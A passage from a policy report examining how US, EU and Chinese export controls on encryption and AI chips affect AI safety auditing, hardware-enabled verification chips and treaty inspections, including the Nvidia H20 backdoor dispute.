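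An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would explicitly let BIS regulate remote access to items under its rules. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power.

Until a court or Congress settles the question, an auditor abroad who only prompts a hosted model faces fairly little legal risk. Interpretability work needs closer access to the model. The company could run the auditor's tools on its own server and return only the results, but it would have to make sure that the tools could not copy the weights out a few at a time.

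Access to model weights within the United States depends partly on whether the law treats them as software or technology, and SIPRI notes that a model may count as either. Showing weights to a foreign colleague is a deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are software in object code form. The deemed export needs no license while the weights are EAR99, but the distinction would matter again if BIS put weights back on its control list.

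### Publishing safety code

Much safety software is open source, and published code without encryption is outside the EAR. The developer does not need to classify it, notify anyone or check who downloads it. Published weights are generally outside the rules too, but Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

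Published encryption code can also be outside the EAR, but anyone who publishes the source code may have to notify the government. Before March 2021, anyone who published source code covered by 5D002 had to email a copy or its web address to the Bureau of Industry and Security and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator. Part 742 of the EAR now requires the email only for "non-standard cryptography", which means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted. A team whose code uses only standard methods such as AES doesn't have to send one.

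The team can publish as soon as it has emailed the notice, without waiting for approval. The compiled program is also outside the EAR if its source code is public and meets the same conditions.

### An evaluation framework for a foreign ministry

Suppose a company in California publishes an evaluation framework that sends questions to a model, scores the answers and calls a standard open-source library to encrypt the results with 256-bit AES. If the company had kept the framework private, it would probably fall under 5D002, because it mainly processes information and uses strong encryption to keep data secret, even though the encryption comes from someone else's library. Since the source code is public and the encryption is standard, the framework is outside the EAR. The company does not have to notify the government, and anyone can download the framework, including a ministry in Brazil.

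The ministry then asks to buy a private version with extra tests and a better display. The new product as a whole is subject to the EAR, although the public code stays outside it. The product's export terms depend on what the ministry wants.

| Version for the Brazilian ministry | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Compiled program with the same standard encryption | 5D002, but License Exception ENC should cover it, with an annual self-classification report |
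| Program with a cipher made for the ministry | License |
| Unpublished source code that includes the encryption | License |
| Private scoring code without encryption, for use with the public framework | Probably EAR99, with no license |

The ministry has a good reason to ask for the source code, because it can't fully trust a score without knowing how the program calculates it. The company can probably provide the code without a license by leaving all the encryption in the public framework and selling the private tests and scoring code as a separate add-on. It would need to plan this early, since separating the encryption from the private code is much harder once programmers have mixed them.

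The company must also check the test questions and model answers for controlled weapons know-how, whatever the program's classification. If Brazil's defense ministry is the buyer and wants tests for a particular missile's targeting model, the add-on could be a munitions item even without encryption. The company should then ask the State Department for a ruling before its engineers discuss the missile with the ministry.

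## One security chip under American, European and Chinese rules

American, European and Chinese officials all use the code 5A002 for security hardware. The European entry closely matches the American one, but the Chinese entry has different tests, so the same chip can need a license in one place and not in another. Suppose an American company makes a guarantee processor, the companion chip in the FlexHEG design that signs statements about an AI chip's work and encrypts its traffic. The company sells the processor to a manufacturer in Munich, which builds it into cards for data centers in Brazil and China.

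### From Munich to Brazil

The American company can ship the processor to Germany under License Exception ENC. When the manufacturer exports its cards, EU law applies, and US rules may still apply to the American chip inside. The main EU law is Regulation 2021/821, which binds every member state directly. Its Annex I lists dual-use items for the whole EU, but national authorities issue individual licenses.

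The annex takes its encryption entry from Wassenaar. Its definition of authentication, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), closely matches the American one. A processor that only signed statements would therefore fall outside the EU entry too, but one that encrypts data is covered. Exporters must also check the security functions of components, so building the processor into a card does not avoid the entry.

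Exporting an Annex I item from the EU always requires authorization, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a trade-software company. But general authorizations work much like US license exceptions. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* describes one that covers exports to close partners such as Japan, Canada and Norway. Another, EU008, covers encryption. Ireland's Department of Enterprise describes it as valid for most countries, but only for certain end uses and types of user. The cryptography must also follow recognized standards, and the user must not be able to change it easily.

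An ordinary company in Brazil could probably receive the cards under EU008. That authorization excludes China, so the manufacturer would need a German license to send the same cards to Shanghai, even though the American company could send the bare processor to a private buyer there under ENC.

EU and US rules differ more on information:

- **Published code.** EU controls do not apply to software in the public domain, including encryption software. In the United States, someone who publishes source code with a non-standard cipher must notify the government.
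- **Research.** The EU exempts "basic scientific research", which must not aim mainly at a practical goal. A project to make attestation cheaper would probably not qualify, but in the United States it could count as fundamental research if the team was free to publish.
- **Foreign colleagues.** The European Union controls electronic transmission of software and technology to places outside its customs territory. It has no general counterpart to the US deemed export rule, so a Chinese engineer in Munich can usually read design documents that would raise a licensing question in California.

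Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* describes EU008 as covering security systems and software but does not mention know-how, so the Munich company would probably need another authorization to send engineering documents to its Brazilian customer. A separate authorization, EU007, lets companies share some software and technology with wholly owned subsidiaries and sister companies in certain countries.

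### What China's lists cover

China controls both imports and exports of some cryptography. It published a list for each in December 2020, and both lists took effect on January 1, 2021, according to CISTEC's *Publication of the Commercial Cryptography Import Licensing List and Export Control List* (2020). New regulations on dual-use exports took effect on December 1, 2024. The accompanying *Export Control List of Dual-Use Items*, from China's Ministry of Commerce, combines the cryptography export list with the nuclear, missile, biological and chemical lists.

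Entry 5A002.a on the merged list covers "security chips", which are integrated circuits that perform cryptographic operations, key management, random number generation or similar functions. The chip must use keys of at least 64 bits for symmetric ciphers, 768 bits for methods based on factoring, or 128 bits for elliptic curves. It must also meet one of two further tests:

- its algorithms are specifically for a field such as electricity, taxation, public security or finance
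- it encrypts at 10 gigabits per second or more, or produces at least 50,000 signatures per second

The American and European entries have no such speed test, and they exclude signatures. China's broader approach is consistent with the State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Cryptography* (2023), which defines commercial cryptography to include authentication. The table compares five versions of the processor, assuming modern key lengths and no mass-market exemption.

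| Version of the processor | US and EU 5A002.a | Chinese 5A002.a |
|---|---|---|
| Signs one statement per second | No | No |
| Can sign 60,000 statements per second | No | Yes |
| Encrypts at 5 gigabits per second | Yes | No |
| Encrypts at 400 gigabits per second | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypts at 5 gigabits per second with algorithms made for power companies | Yes | Yes |

A designer could stay below the Chinese threshold of 10 gigabits per second by limiting the processor's speed. In the US government's 2023 example of a self-limiting product, the outside link carried 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second, so a processor just fast enough to encrypt that link would fall outside the Chinese entry. A processor that encrypted all the traffic inside an AI data center would almost certainly exceed the threshold.

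The Chinese entry probably covers a separate guarantee processor more clearly than it covers an AI chip with built-in encryption. The label "security chips" suggests dedicated devices, although the entry's description includes chips that perform cryptographic functions only "in part".

China's list also has no close equivalent of the US entry for AI chips. Entry 4A003 covers fast computers, but it counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and AI models mostly use shorter numbers. A processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, even if its TPP, the American measure, is 15,000.

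The import list is shorter than the export list and does not name security chips. But it covers encryption cards that have cryptography as their main function and encrypt at 10 gigabits per second or more, so the Munich card might need a Chinese import license, although the processor alone would not. If the card's main function were ordinary networking, it might need neither an import nor an export license.

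To get a license, the importer submits a contract, a technical description of the cryptography and a certificate naming the end user and end use. The Ministry of Commerce reviews these with the State Cryptography Administration. Since the American company also sends its classification request to an office at Fort Meade, cryptographic agencies in both countries could receive a description of the same chip.

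China also controls testing equipment. Much like its American counterpart, Chinese entry 5B002.b covers equipment specially designed to measure, test, evaluate or validate listed security products. A Chinese laboratory that built a rig for checking a listed guarantee processor would need a license to send the rig to a partner abroad.

### Why the lists are drifting apart

The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, so any one member, including Russia, can block a new entry. Explaining its 2025 list update, the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behavior since its attack on Ukraine for difficulties in reaching agreement. The multilateral export control groups still changed some of their lists in 2024, but governments that want faster controls now write their own.

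Finland's September 2024 national list, for example, covers AI chips with a TPP of at least 6,000 and combined data links of at least 600 gigabytes per second, according to the unofficial English version in Aalto University's *National control list* (2024). The main US threshold is a TPP of 4,800, regardless of link speed. A chip as fast as Nvidia's H200 but with only 400 gigabytes per second of links would therefore be on the American list but not the Finnish one.

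Governments have coordinated some of these additions. The UK government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* describes certain very low-temperature chips in nearly the same words as Finland's list. In September 2024 the United States added controls on items corresponding to those on Finland's list, along with a license exception for countries with comparable controls. Finland's list took effect on September 15, and Finland qualified for the exception two days later, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs in *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland*. The exception gives countries a commercial reason to copy each other's entries, and that incentive may partly replace the pressure for consensus.

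The EU has begun to turn national controls into common ones. The 2025 update to its dual-use control list added a "500" series for items outside the multilateral lists (Hogan Lovells, *EU updates dual-use control list*). The update made Finland's controls on quantum technology and some chipmaking equipment EU-wide (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*). But Finland's national list still covered high-performance chips such as GPUs in July 2026, when the EU published it with the Spanish and Dutch lists. Publication lets other member states require licenses for the same items (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*).

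The newest EU list took effect on November 20, 2026. AEB reports that it expanded the entry for integrated circuits and added "certain libraries" to the information-security part. The makers of the guarantee processor would have to check its firmware libraries again, even if the code had not changed.

Countries can also apply the same Wassenaar wording differently. Under US guidance, the encryption entry does not cover a chip whose encryption is permanently disabled. Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* says that products with unused or dormant encryption still need a review. It also lists chips with encryption accelerators as unlikely to qualify for mass-market treatment, which the United States allows for some components. The Canadian guidance still discusses Note 4, which is no longer on the US list, so parts of the guidance may be out of date.

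### The H20 and the fear of backdoors

A fully licensed chip may still not reach customers if the importing country distrusts its security features. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower AI chip it had designed for China under US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

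Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as a warning against such features.

The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Its suspicion was not absurd, since members of Congress were openly proposing to require new functions in such chips, but those proposals didn't show that chips already on sale had a backdoor. Nvidia's denial was also hard to verify, because a buyer can't easily prove that a complex chip has no hidden function.

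In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the same regulator had gone further and told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. These limits suggest that China also wanted to build up its own chip industry, since the November guidance reportedly applied to foreign chips regardless of their security features.

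The dispute shows how a security feature that helps an export in one country can stop an import in another. If the US location bill became law, a company might add a location check to comply, and a Chinese regulator could refuse the chip because of it. In the 1990s companies dealt with conflicting demands by selling a weaker, export-grade version abroad, but the bill would ban US exports of a version with no approved way to detect diversion. The company could perhaps rely on audits instead, but a government that distrusts a location check may not welcome American auditors.

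Chinese requirements can also cause problems under US rules. A Chinese customer might want the guarantee processor to use SM4, China's national cipher, instead of AES. The change would generally require another US classification request, as well as sales reports if officials regarded it as customization.

### Inspecting a rival's hardware

An AI treaty might depend on guarantee processors in both American and Chinese data centers. Each side would have to be sure that the other's chips reported accurately and that its own chips contained no foreign backdoor. A signature alone can't show this, because a chip with a hidden flaw can sign a false statement.

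Inspectors would want samples, test equipment and design documents, all of which may be controlled. The table assumes that a separate guarantee processor, which meets both countries' encryption tests, is sent to the other country's government laboratory. The entry "ENC may cover it" assumes that the processor uses standard cryptography that the user can't easily change.

| What the inspectors want | From the United States to China | From China to the United States |
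|---|---|---|
| Sample processor | ENC may cover it | License |
| Specially designed test rig | ENC may cover it | License |
| Unpublished know-how for building the processor | License | License |
| Published source code | No license, after any required notice | No license |

If the American sample came in a sealed unit with an H200-class AI chip, it would also need a license under the chip controls. China's export control law covers transfers by Chinese citizens and organizations to foreign ones, so a Chinese engineer might need a license even to explain a controlled design to an American inspector at a meeting in Beijing.

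Officials who wanted an agreement could grant all these licenses, but they would also have security reasons to refuse. Design documents that help an inspector find a backdoor can also help an attacker find a weakness, and may help a rival build better chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could reach a design they trust by reviewing an existing one, developing a new one together, or combining parts that each side makes separately. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would be good enough, partly because companies rush products to market and buyers can't judge how secure they are.

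In the third approach, data would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor could not secretly change the result. The two blocs would still need a sealed enclosure that both trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie accept that this would raise overhead, for example from 5% to 10%.

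This design would be harder to cheat but easier to sabotage. If any mismatch locks the device, a bloc that can make its processor give a wrong answer can shut down the other's AI chips. The H20 dispute suggests that governments care about both risks.

### Permissive action links

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Locks on a rival's weapons could make Americans safer, but explaining how to build the locks might reveal secrets about American weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, took the cautious route of describing the idea in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt such locks.

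After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration debated giving the technology to Pakistan. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the administration decided against it because of legal restrictions, even though the United States had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive aspects of nuclear security. Pakistan also feared that American locks might contain a secret kill switch. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including training and detection equipment.

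The case supports the worry that secrecy rules can block a safety measure that both governments might want. But changing those rules might not be enough, since Pakistan would still have feared a kill switch. Guarantee processors are harder in one respect because, unlike a nuclear lock, they have to convince a rival as well as their owner. However, engineers could publish most of a guarantee processor's design, which would be far riskier for a nuclear weapon.

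### Four possible remedies

Open designs would remove the most legal barriers, because published technology is largely outside American, European and Chinese controls. Engineers from all three places could study the same files. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source projects for security chips, as possible starting points. But publication would not prove that a factory had built the chip to the design, and it would not necessarily reveal every weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public encryption standards, and they consider physical defenses even harder to check.

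Joint manufacture could address the gap between the published design and the finished chip. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc watch the factory and that inspectors take apart a random sample of chips, for example one in 1,000. If an attacker had altered 1,000 chips, the chance of sampling at least one would be:

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

With 100 altered chips, the chance of detection falls to about 10%, and with one it is 0.1%. Yet an attacker may need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, as Aarne and Petrie note. Sampling would work much better against a secret data center full of altered chips. Joint work would also require many transfers of controlled know-how before the first chip left the factory.

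A treaty could exempt those transfers. License Exception GOV, which covers some US exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safeguards, is a precedent. A similar exemption for an AI inspection agency could cover samples, test rigs and design documents, with rules on who may see them. But it would probably have to wait for an agreement that does not yet exist, and engineers need to share designs before then to find out whether such an agreement could work. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most necessary for treaty verification are the least mature.

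Governments could act sooner by adding a common note to their control lists. Global Affairs Canada describes one model, a Wassenaar understanding that exempts products specially designed for medical use. A similar note could exempt AI verification equipment, with conditions on published designs and standard cryptography to prevent companies from relabeling ordinary encryption products to qualify.

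Such a note would need Russia's consent at Wassenaar and would not bind China, which is not a member. The EU, the United States and their partners could adopt it nationally, as they have done with new controls. Allies could then test verification hardware together more easily, but China would have to adopt a matching exemption before it and the United States could exchange designs freely.

### Measured and predicted costs

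There are good figures on how much trade the controls cover, but few on what the differences between them cost. EU member states authorized €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, up from €71 billion in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, at 25% of the total by value. Member states refused 487 transactions.

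These figures cover everything on the dual-use lists, including machine tools and chemicals. They show that a large trade can exist under strict rules, but not how many companies gave up on a sale, paid for a second classification or designed a separate version of a product. The Commission has started evaluating the regulation and could collect some of this information by asking companies.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chip in the quarter that ended in April 2025, because the United States had begun to require a license for sales to China. This was before the backdoor dispute. In the quarter that ended in October, after both governments had intervened, Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales. It blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China for the missing orders, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the backdoor allegations.

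The 10% overhead for duplicate security parts in guarantee processors is only an illustration. No joint inspection has taken place, so nobody has measured how long it would take to license one. A small trial could provide some evidence. Laboratories in the United States, Europe and China could exchange one openly designed security chip and a test rig, then publish how many licenses they needed, how long each took and which documents they had to withhold.
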